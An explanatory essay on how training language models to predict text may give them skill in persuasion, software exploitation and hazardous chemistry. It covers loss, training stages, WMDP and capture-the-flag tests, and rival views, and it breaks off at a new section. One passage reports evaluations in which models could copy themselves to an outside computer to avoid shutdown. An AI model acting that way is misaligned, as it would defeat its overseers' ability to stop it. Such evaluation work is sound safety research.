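# How learning to predict human text gives language models skill in persuasion, software exploitation and hazardous chemistry

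## How a text predictor is trained and how dangerous skills are measured

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a piece of writing continues by training on a very large body of text. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants all start out this way. People wrote most of that text, including propagandists, hackers and chemists. Researchers in AI safety disagree about how much of those writers' skill a model acquires when it learns to predict their words. The disagreement is partly about training, which now has several stages with different aims, and partly about testing, because the available tests capture only some of what people mean by a skill such as persuasion.

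### Predicting the next token

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list for Beam, a model Reflection AI released in 2026, has 151,936 entries (Reflection AI, *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns each entry on its list a probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and computes new probabilities for the next token. It answers questions the same way. After a line asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good predictor gives a high probability to "Charles" and, once that is added, to "Darwin".

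During training the right answer is whatever token came next in the source, so nobody has to label anything. The penalty for each prediction is the cross-entropy loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A token given probability 0.25 costs 2 bits, because −log₂ 0.25 = 2. A token given 0.5 costs 1 bit, and a certain and correct prediction costs nothing. In the example above, "all" would cost about 1.2 bits and "that" about 3.6. Spreading the probability evenly over Beam's whole list would cost 17.2 bits every time. Over a text of N tokens the loss is the average:

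loss = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ p(token | all earlier tokens)

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower this average, then moves on to more text. Because different models split text into pieces differently, developers often divide the total by the number of bytes (for English, roughly the number of characters) and report bits per byte, as Reflection AI does.

Under this penalty, a model gets the lowest loss by accurately predicting what people do, including their mistakes. Suppose a model trains on records of amateur chess games, with each move treated as one token, and in one recurring position three players in four make the sound move while the fourth blunders. A model that assigns the two moves probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 has an average loss of 0.81 bits. A model that assigns 0.99 to the sound move and 0.01 to the blunder has an average loss of 1.67 bits, because its loss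 is more than 6 bits each time a player blunders.

The sampling temperature, T, controls how the program uses these probabilities to choose its output. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 1.0, the probabilities stay the same, and the chess model blunders in a quarter of its games, like the players it learned from. At 0.5, the odds in favor of the sound move rise from 3:1 to 9:1, so the model plays it 90% of the time. Near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move. Changing the temperature requires no further training.

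A low loss is weak evidence of any one skill. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, pointed out that developers can forecast a large model's loss quite precisely from small models, but mostly cannot forecast which abilities it will have. Reflection AI found the same regularity in the loss across four orders of magnitude of compute. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in a chemistry paper are ordinary English, so a model could improve a good deal on the few that depend on knowing chemistry and barely change the average.

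### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first stage and covers by far the most text. Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, drawn from 13.7 trillion distinct ones, with some sources repeated more than twice. The company deliberately favoured technical material, so the tokens are not a representative sample of human writing. Code made up 35% of the mixture, and science, engineering and mathematics 24%. English web pages made up another 35%.

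This stage produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. A prompt such as "The translation of 'cat' in French is" gets a useful answer because the answer is the likely continuation. A direct instruction may not get one, since, as Bowman notes, a base model tends to continue an instruction instead of following it. For example, given one exam question, it may well write the next question instead of an answer.

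Everything after that is post-training, which comes in two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. The model is still learning to imitate, but from a smaller and better selected set. The examples can also come from another model. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which about 1,000 such examples were enough to produce a highly capable model. So few examples seem unlikely to teach a subject from scratch. They may mostly bring out what the model could already do, which researchers call elicitation. Prompting alone can have the same effect. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, could solve harder problems if a user asked it to write out its reasoning,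 but according to Bowman, people discovered this only several months after the model was in wide use.

In reinforcement learning, the other kind of training, the model produces its own attempts instead of imitating examples. Training strengthens whatever earned a reward, even if it resembles nothing a person has written. Sometimes the reward comes from human preferences, usually through a reward model, which is a second model trained to score outputs as people would. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check that the answer is right or the code runs.

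Over the past few years, reinforcement learning has grown from a finishing touch into a major part of training. Reflection AI pretrained Beam in under four weeks on 6,144 chips, then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on about 10,500 of the same chips, generating more than 100 million attempts. Some of the computing in the second stage went into producing attempts rather than learning from them, so the chip counts somewhat overstate its size relative to pretraining. The company reports that abilities kept rising as it added computing to this stage, with no sign of levelling off. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. The boundary between pretraining and post-training has also blurred. Between the two, Beam had a "midtraining" phase on material selected for being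 verifiably correct, including competitive programming and command-line work.

Testing a model at different stages of training helps show where its dangerous skills come from. If a base model already shows a skill, that skill must come from prediction. If the skill appears only after reinforcement learning, it might have another origin, or the base model might have had it all along but needed the right prompt to show it. Most published safety tests are run on finished products, so they cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

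### Knowing, doing and being disposed to do

A dual-use skill can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Finding flaws in software is the standard example, because people repairing a program and people attacking it both start by looking for its flaws. Persuasion is used in vaccination campaigns and in propaganda, and knowledge of how compounds react can be used for medicine or poisoning. Removing a dual-use skill from a model has drawbacks. For example, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) caution in *The WMDP Benchmark* that deleting security knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers.

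The word "capability" often covers three things: knowledge, such as the fact that an acid and a base neutralise each other; the ability to carry out a task, such as working out the concentration of an unknown acid from a series of measurements without losing track halfway; and the disposition to do the task or refuse when asked. The dispute over imitation concerns only knowledge and ability, because post-training can change a model's disposition while leaving the other two in place.

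A model can score low on a test because of its instructions rather than a lack of knowledge. SciGuard, a chemistry assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, was instructed to pick an answer at random whenever a multiple-choice question might involve dangerous information. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) reports that GPT-4 alone scored 69% on questions about chemical security, while SciGuard scored 43% with the same underlying model. A lack of ability can also partly explain what looks like good behaviour. Reflection AI staged scenarios in which a model could copy itself to an outside computer before a shutdown, and several of the models that never tried had failed to detect that the shutdown would cut their work short.

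### How researchers measure the three skills

Persuasion experiments measure changes in people's stated opinions. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Experimenters randomly assign them either to read or discuss a model's arguments or to a comparison group, then compare the groups' average ratings. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups is good evidence that the arguments changed the ratings. The experiments don't show whether the change lasts or affects how anyone votes or spends money. Participants have also agreed to pay attention, unlike people who come across arguments online. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and found that AI-written content could change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, but that documented use of AI for manipulation was not yet widespread.

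Software exploitation is easier to score, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. In a "capture-the-flag" challenge, the tester hides a string of characters, called the flag, on a computer with a known weakness, and the model has to find and exploit that weakness to read the flag. Reflection AI gave Beam 50 such challenges from Irregular, a security-testing firm, each on an isolated network with a limit of 1,000 commands and no partial credit. Irregular keeps the challenges private, which rules out memorised solutions. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but failed the only expert-level one. The two best models in the comparison solved 31 of the 50. Solving a challenge shows that a model can carry out an attack, which a quiz cannot show. But no defenders watch the test network, and the challenges do not cover keeping access after a break-in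 or finding new flaws at scale in well-protected systems. A low score is also hard to interpret, because it depends on the tools and time the testers allow. Reflection AI had not tuned its set-up for security work and expects that a better one would have raised Beam's results.

Nobody can responsibly test hazardous chemistry skills directly, so researchers use questions instead. The best known set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, from Li and colleagues, which covers biology, computer security and chemistry. Experts wrote four-option questions about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or is part of dangerous knowledge, and removed whatever they judged too sensitive to publish. One version of the paper gives the total as 4,157 questions; later users work with 3,668, of which 408 concern chemistry. Testers usually give the model the question, the options and the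 word "Answer:", then take whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability as the next token. The model writes nothing, so it cannot refuse. Reflection AI measured scores between 58.6% and 78.2% for the models it compared, with Beam at 62.4%. Blind guessing gives 25%. Small gaps between models mean little. For a similar group of models, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) puts the margin of error on the chemistry questions at more than 4 percentage points either way.

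WMDP tests only knowledge, so, as Li and colleagues make clear, a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that fails the questions probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model that passes may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The chemistry section is also broader than its name suggests, since 130 of the 412 questions in the original count are on general knowledge. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for more sensitive ones, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Accuracy was close to that on the public set, which is somewhat reassuring, but they report no such check for chemistry.

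Bengio and colleagues use "evaluation gap" to mean that results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk. In Reflection AI's biology tests, for example, Beam scored 61% on questions about practical laboratory work with human pathogens, where 31% is already above the median for expert biologists. But when ten people without a scientific background had five hours to plan a hazardous laboratory project with an early version of Beam, an expert marker gave nine of the ten plans zero points. The trial was too small to show whether the low scores came from gaps in the model's knowledge, its refusals, or questions the novices failed to ask.

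According to the imitation argument, much of a language model's skill in persuasion, software exploitation and hazardous chemistry comes from learning to predict human text, because predicting that text well requires acquiring the skills that produced it. One rival view is that imitation teaches only the form of a skill, so the model writes like an expert but can't do what the expert does. The other is that prediction supplies raw material, such as facts and fragments of method, which only later training turns into skill.

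## The case that predicting text means acquiring its authors' skills

The imitation argument starts from the fact that the words in a document depend on things outside it, such as what its author knew and wanted, or how an experiment turned out. A model is trained only on the words, but it can predict them better if it captures more of this background, which includes the author's skill. This reasoning applies to harmful skills as well as harmless ones. If it explains how a model learns chess from game records, it should also explain how a model learns to attack software from attackers' write-ups.

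### How its holders put it

Andreas (2022) makes the most cautious version of this case in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He claims that current models, while predicting the next word, sometimes form approximate, partial representations of what the writer believes, wants and intends, and that these representations affect the model's output much as a writer's state of mind affects the writer's words. One of his examples is a sentence that promises the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so common phrases are little help in continuing the sentence. A good predictor needs some idea of what else someone who does believe it would think.

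Andreas's evidence includes a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever, who trained a small model on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. A single number inside the model tracked the reviewer's attitude and distinguished positive reviews from negative ones with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed that number at its highest or lowest value, the model wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews to match. In 2021 Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Andreas studied models given simple laboratory protocols and found that the models kept track of which beakers were full. After the researchers edited a model's internal representation of a beaker to make it empty, the model never generated an instruction to pour that beaker out. However, representing an attitude or an empty beaker is not the same as having a skill, and Andreas stresses that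 such findings cover only a small part of what people believe and want.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes the broader claim that a powerful language model probably could not get by with simulating only the author of a text. What people write depends on their surroundings, so predicting a news report means modelling the event as well as the reporter. The paper compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text, in which people write, websites publish, and developers collect and filter. Predicting its pictures well requires a model of whatever the camera points at, and of things outside the frame that may later affect the picture. The paper offers this as a plausible account of language models, not an established one, and lists "a loose collection of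 heuristics" among the alternatives.

NVIDIA's *AI Opener* reports a public conversation from March 2023 in which Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, said that a network trained to predict the next word learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". He called the text a projection of the world, and the remark also circulates as a paraphrase in which text is the shadow of the processes that caused it. According to the transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he reasoned that a network that seems to learn only statistical correlations has to represent what produced them in order to compress them really well. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a model could deduce people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, among other things, from next-token prediction.

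The cross-entropy loss in bits is also the length, per token, of the shortest compressed file that could store the text using the model's predictions. A short rule that generates many tokens takes less space than a list of those tokens.

### The premises

The argument needs three premises, any of which could fail while the others hold:

1. The text records skilled work.
2. Skill changes which words come next.
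3. Training finds the skill more cheaply than it memorises the skill's outputs.

The least controversial claim is that text records skilled work. Skilled people write down a great deal, and developers such as Reflection AI seek out what they write. But this text usually records finished work. A published chess game, for example, lists the moves the players made but not the ones they considered and rejected.

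Predicting the next word of a text can require the skill used to write it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28. Without the method for multiplying large numbers, a predictor cannot single out 9,716 from thousands of other numbers of about the same size. Marks, Lindsey and Olah also argue that predicting a wide range of chess games requires knowing the rules. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, make a similar point about a conversation between two physicists, whose next words depend on physics.

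Many words don't depend on special skill, though, because any fluent writer would choose them. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of research models of different sizes. Tokens with almost no loss were by far the most common, and most of the average loss came from a minority with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits each. So once a model has learned ordinary English, most of the remaining room for improvement is in these high-loss tokens, where skill could matter. But some of them are hard to predict because they are nearly random, like a stranger's surname, and no skill would help.

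Memorising is least plausible when a skill has to cover a huge number of cases. Michaud and colleagues use the sum 2534 + 7261 as an example. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and a model that memorised sums would need an entry for each. A single addition routine covers them all, including pairs that never appear in the training text.

When a skill has few common outputs, memorising them can be easier than learning the skill. Many chess games begin with one of a modest number of standard openings, and memorising those is easier than learning to play. Later in the game almost every position is new, so memorised moves no longer help. Similarly, a model might memorise the description of a famous software flaw if thousands of pages repeat it in nearly the same words. Learning to analyse programs would help it much more if those pages covered thousands of different flaws.

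Sutskever has since become more guarded about how deep this learning goes. In a later interview, which Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he still described the training text as the world "as projected by people onto text". But he also said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and that a teenager who has seen a tiny fraction of the data knows less than a model, but more deeply. If so, training may often produce something between a memorised list and the full skill.

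### Inferring who is writing

A predictor does not know who wrote the text it is reading. Researchers can treat the writer as a hidden variable, the latent author, whose knowledge, skill and aims the predictor infers from the text so far. Elementary probability then shows how the author affects the next token. For any one possible author, the probability that this person wrote the text and that a given token comes next is:

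P(author | text so far) × P(next token | author, text so far)

Only one of the possible authors wrote the text, so adding up these products gives the total probability of the token:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(author | text so far) × P(next token | author, text so far)

The sum runs over all possible authors, or over types of author if that is detailed enough. The first factor, the probability of each author given the text so far, comes from Bayes' rule. It is proportional to how common such authors are, multiplied by how likely they were to write that text. Every new token therefore changes the estimate of who is writing.

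Suppose a web page describes mixing acetic acid with ethanol to make ethyl acetate, a solvent in nail-polish remover. A fifth of the people who write such pages are chemists, and the rest are laypeople. At a certain point in the text, a chemist would use the word "equimolar" with probability 0.05 and a layperson with probability 0.001. The probability that the writer is a chemist and uses the word there is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the probability that the writer is a layperson and uses it is 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008. Seeing the word therefore raises the probability that the writer is a chemist from 0.2 to 0.01 / 0.0108, or about 0.93.

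A few words later the page names the product. Suppose for simplicity that the name is one token, and that chemists give the right product with probability 0.9 and laypeople with probability 0.05. A predictor that has learned the chemistry and uses the clue about the author assigns the right name a probability of 0.93 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.05, or about 0.84. If that name comes next, the predictor's loss is about 0.26 bits. A predictor that has learned the chemistry but ignores the clue still uses the original 0.2 probability that the author is a chemist, so it assigns the name 0.22 and has a loss of 2.18 bits. A predictor that has learned only as much chemistry as laypeople know assigns 0.05 and has a loss of 4.32 bits.

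About half of the 4-bit saving comes from knowing the chemistry and half from recognising the chemist, but recognising the chemist saves nothing without knowledge of the chemistry. A predictor that identified the writer as a chemist with certainty, but could not tell which of 20 plausible products was right, would give each a probability of 0.05. Its loss would be 4.32 bits, the same as for the predictor with a layperson's knowledge.

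The formula also explains why a model can have a skill without showing it. If the page had been full of beginners' mistakes, the best prediction would have been another mistake, even from a model that knew the answer. Andreas describes an experiment that fits this account, in which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans asked language models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58% with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fewer than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained the answers. Even with the best prompt, 42% of the answers were wrong, so choosing the right author did not make up for everything the models lacked.

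An ideal predictor's probabilities must satisfy the formula, but a network could produce similar probabilities without representing authors. Andreas tested whether a small network would represent them, using an artificial encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. Type A authors believed one set of statements, type B authors believed another, and type O authors believed everything in both sets, including contradictions. He trained the network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labelling who had written which. Each article the network produced read like the work of one author, with 31% consistent with type A, 33% with type B and 36% only with type O. After the fifth token, a simple statistical test on the network's internal state could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the internal state to the average for type A, 89% of the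 statements that followed were type A statements.

So a network can learn to identify authors without labels, just by predicting their words. But the authors in Andreas's experiment differed only in which statements they listed, and listing statements takes no skill. Chess models are a closer test because they appear to estimate a player's strength from the moves so far.

### What propaganda, exploits and chemistry papers reveal

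A propagandist who wants readers to distrust a neighbouring country decides which facts to leave out, whom to blame and when to tell a story about a suffering family. A model that has worked out the writer's aim and audience can predict many of these choices. The finished article is therefore a detailed record of technique, but it contains almost no information about whether the technique worked. Each word counts equally towards the training loss, whether or not the article persuaded anyone. A model does get some indirect evidence, because successful articles are copied and quoted more often and readers' comments record some reactions. But prediction mostly teaches a model how propagandists write, which is not quite the same as what persuades people.

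A write-up of a software exploit usually explains a flaw in a program, includes code that exploits it and often shows what happened when the author ran the code. The flaw follows from the program, and the code works only if it fits the flaw, so being able to trace what a program does helps a model predict a large share of the technical tokens. Most published exploits also work, because people seldom publish failed attempts.

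The write-up omits the search for the flaw. Its author may have spent weeks on dead ends, but the published version starts from the answer. Prediction therefore gives a model more practice at explaining flaws than at finding them. Andreas adds that a network that performs a fixed number of steps per token cannot in general match standard planning methods, which explore many branches for as long as they need to. Writing out intermediate steps helps, but uses up the limited amount of text that the network can take into account.

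The methods section of a chemistry paper records the chemists' decisions about materials and conditions, while the results section reports what came out, which they could not choose. Hubinger and colleagues' camera analogy fits best here, because a predictor that modelled only the authors' opinions would do worse on the results than one that modelled how substances behave. But papers leave out much tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. A paper may give a temperature but not what an experienced chemist would do if the mixture looked wrong, and it rarely includes failed attempts. Training on prediction does not directly reward a model for learning what never affects the text.

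A model trained on all three kinds of document also learns to predict authors with harmful aims. Andreas noted in 2022 that people could prompt a model to simulate someone with malign intentions. Such a prompt selects an author whose skill the model may already have learned to predict, rather than supplying the skill itself.

### Whether training will find a rare skill

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that training will produce a skill because that skill would lower the loss. A model has a limited size and a limited amount of training, and it can lower the loss in many other ways, so it may not acquire the skill. Hubinger and colleagues concede that simulating more of the world brings diminishing returns. They expect a model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant events.

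Learning a specialised skill can lower a model's average loss by a very small amount. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on the skill, and that having it lowers the loss on each such token by 4 bits, as in the chemistry example. The average loss then falls by 4/100,000, or 0.00004 bits per token. A slight improvement in predicting punctuation that lowered the average loss by 0.001 bits per token would have 25 times the effect.

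Michaud and colleagues offer a theory of what happens in this situation. They suppose that prediction breaks down into many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a given quantum or hasn't. Training picks up the most useful ones first. If all quanta save about the same amount when they apply, the most useful are the ones that apply most often. The theory also assumes that frequency falls off steadily down the list, so that the k-th quantum applies to a fraction of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+α), for some positive number α. Adding up the savings from everything a model has not yet learned gives:

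loss after learning n quanta = unavoidable loss + constant × n^(−α)

Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.083 for the Pythia models. At that value, doubling the number of quanta removes only about 6% of the avoidable loss. A model could therefore learn many specialised skills while its average loss barely falls, so it may learn a skill even if that skill has little effect on the loss.

According to the theory, larger models trained on more text get further down the list, which is one reply to the rarity objection. A larger network has room for more quanta, and more text helps because, on this account, a model needs to see some minimum number of examples of each one. Even one token in 100,000 would come to 137 million tokens in the 13.7 trillion distinct tokens that Reflection AI used for Beam. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, a 2026 extension of the theory, assumes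 that repeated passes over the same text create no new rare skills, so learning them depends on the amount of unique text.

Michaud and colleagues found the predicted pattern when they trained networks on 500 small logic puzzles, some far more common than others. The networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, however, predictions of most tokens improved gradually over several model sizes, which the theory can explain only by supposing that many quanta contribute to each token. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. The ordering by frequency has more support. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) finds that models learn rare tokens substantially later in training than common ones.

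Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested the objection more stringently in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented 320,000 people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and mixed their short biographies into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, learned almost none of the facts when biographies made up 25% of the mixture or less. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped. At 20%, the model recalled almost nothing even after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

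Their explanation is that training fills a model's limited capacity with whatever lowers the loss most per unit of space. For a small model, that is almost always more general English. A fact that makes up too small a share of the training text is not worth storing, however many times it appears in total. A large number of examples, such as the 137 million above, is therefore not enough to show that a model will learn what they contain.

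The same experiments also support the reply about size, because the threshold falls as models grow. In a further test with biographies of varying frequency, Gu and colleagues found that the threshold was proportional to about 1/M^1.15, where M is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. They saw a similar trend for facts from Wikipedia in three families of openly available models, though the slope differed between families. The rarity objection can therefore be right about a skill for one model but no longer apply once the developer trains a larger one.

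Developers also affect the threshold through the text they choose. When Gu and colleagues added compact restatements of real Wikipedia biographies, amounting to 30% of the originals' length, the model learned 20 times as many facts. A company that favours technical material, as Reflection AI did, is likely to push some rare technical skills over the threshold, whether or not it intends to.

The other reply is that rare skills share parts with common ones. Random birth dates are close to a worst case for a learner because knowing one doesn't help with the next. Finding flaws in software, by contrast, draws on reading code, following a calculation and spotting exceptions, all of which also help a model predict plenty of other text. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, build this into the theory of quanta by making the time needed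 to learn a skill proportional to its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, divided by how often it is useful. For example, a network would find it much easier to learn to compute x^8 after learning to square a number, because squaring three times gives the answer. A skill that is 100 times rarer than another can be learned just as early if existing abilities have made it 100 times easier.

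Minniti and colleagues tested this idea on small logic tasks, some of which built on others. When a combined task appeared only slightly more often than the simpler task it built on, networks learned the simpler one first. When it appeared five times as often, they mostly learned the combined task directly. Rare dangerous skills with common components look more like the first case, where networks build on what they have already learned, though the experiments used toy networks, not language models.

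The best evidence for language models comes from *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026). Liu, Sun and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters at about 20 points during pretraining. They used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 that combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models learned the tasks in much the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, even when their training data differed a lot. In 54 of 76 comparisons, they learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. The exceptions count against a strict version of the theory. Scores on some combinations, mainly those that involved reversing a word, also stayed near zero throughout pretraining. Learning the parts may make a combination easier to learn, but it does not ensure that a model will learn it.

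The threshold also remains when a skill shares parts with other skills. Gu and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which models had to learn from the rare material how to calculate the slope of a line between two points. The calculation takes only two subtractions and a division, but small models failed at it until the examples were common enough.

These results allow a rough prediction of how readily models learn each of the three dangerous skills. Persuasive writing is common in advertisements, speeches and opinion columns, so even fairly small models should learn its techniques. Text about exploiting software is rarer, but exploitation relies mostly on ordinary programming skills, and programming makes up a large share of modern training data. Hazardous chemistry combines textbook chemistry with specialised facts that appear in few documents and are hard to infer from other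 knowledge. If the imitation argument is right, models should learn those specialised facts last, and developers should find them the easiest to keep out by removing text from the training data.

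## Two opposing views: imitation gives only the form of a skill, or only its raw material

Critics of the imitation argument agree that language models can write text that looks expert, but they disagree about how much ability models gain by learning to write it. On the form-only view, they gain almost none, so a model might write exploit code that looks right but doesn't run. The raw-material view is that models learn facts and methods from text, but these become skill only after a model has acted and found out what works.

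### Stochastic parrots

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave the form-only view its best-known slogan, "stochastic parrot". The paper starts from the idea in linguistics that a language is a system of signs, each of which pairs a form, such as a spelling, with a meaning. Training text contains only the forms. A reader connects the word "salt" with a white substance that dissolves in water, while a model has only the other words that tend to appear near it. The paper concludes that a language model stitches together forms it has observed, according to how they usually combine and partly by chance (hence "stochastic"), "without any reference to meaning".

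Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had earlier made the point with a story about an intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. After listening long enough to the two people who use the cable, the octopus can pass for one of them. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, and nothing it has overheard will help it answer.

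Bender and colleagues argue that such a system easily fools people because they interpret words by reflexively imagining who wrote them and why, even when no one wrote them. Their example is a fluent biography of a Russian mercenary leader that GPT-3 produced from a prompt of a few lines. According to the imitation argument, a good predictor also infers the author behind a text, but Bender and colleagues think only the reader does.

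In 2021 they could point to experiments on the language-understanding tests that models were then passing. Researchers removed accidental cues from the questions and found that the models had been relying on those cues.

Language models could be dangerous even if the form-only view is right. The same paper warned that extremists could use GPT-3 to fill recruitment boards with posts in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, so that newcomers would think many people shared their views. A reader reacts only to the words, so form may be a large part of the skill of persuasion. An exploit, by contrast, has to run on a real computer, and a chemical procedure has to work with real substances.

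Bender still holds that language models only manipulate form, as she said in El País's interview *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026). In November she said in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that there is no mind behind the text. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Inie add that even flawless performance of a task would not make a system intelligent.

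People use "stochastic parrot" to refer to several different arguments. The researcher David Manheim wrote a paper to separate them, as Singal reports in *Here’s An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*. One argument is that models lack meaning, understanding or a mind. No test score could refute Bender and Inie's version of this claim, so it doesn't predict whether a model's exploit will work. Another argument is that models will fail at tasks that need more than familiar patterns of words. This claim can be tested, and it is the one that matters for dangerous skills.

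### Errors that follow the probability of words

The most careful tests came from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. They asked what problem a system developed to solve and looked for traces of that problem in its mistakes. They compare this to back pain in humans, whose spines evolved in animals that walked on four legs. Because language models developed to predict internet text, the researchers expected them to do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

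In one task, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

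How common a task was also affected accuracy. People on the internet often use a shift of 13 places to hide spoilers and jokes, and a shift of 12 is more than 100 times rarer. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

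The apocalypse sentence fits the form-only view, since it is good English and starts with the right letter but has nothing to do with the message. The overall results, however, fit a partly learned skill better than no skill. A model with no decoding skill would almost never recover a whole unlikely sentence by luck, so even 13% is a sign of some ability. A partly learned skill would also work less well on unlikely sentences. Suppose a model does the letter-by-letter work unreliably, so that its working favours the true sentence over a rival by 20 to 1. If both sentences are equally common in English, the model should give the true one a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. If the rival is 100 times more common, the odds become 20 to 100, and the probability falls to about 17%. A perfect decoder would have such strong evidence for the true sentence that it would not matter how common the sentences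 were.

A year later McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. Much of the gap between common and rare tasks had closed. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely, but its worst result was close to GPT-4's best. It also had more trouble with rare tasks when the researchers made them harder, for example by giving it lists to sort in which every word began with the same letter.

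In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) found a weaker sign of the same habit. They gave small models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. A random string is no evidence for any shift, yet each model favoured some over others. Because there was no right answer, the result shows the models' default guesses, not how well they decode.

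Mathematics provides stronger evidence against the form-only view. In 2023 many mathematicians still assumed that language models could retrieve results but not produce new ones. *When machines do math*, a mathematician's article in The Indian Express, concedes that this assumption "has not aged well". In 2025 models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 several models scored 42. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 160 years. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, so a proof that only looked right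 would have failed.

So language models can do more than imitate the look of expert work, at least in mathematics. It is harder to judge from these results whether prediction teaches only the look, because the models had also gone through reinforcement learning. Pretraining may have supplied the form and later training the rest.

It is also unclear how far the ability extends. Understanding AI raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Sceptics can also cite a test by Hector Zenil and colleagues of how well models find the rule behind data and predict what comes next. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that some newer models did worse on it than older ones. But the test scores models against a perfect standard that no human could reach either, and it doesn't cover persuasion,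 software exploitation or hazardous chemistry.

### "Next-token predictor" as the name of a task

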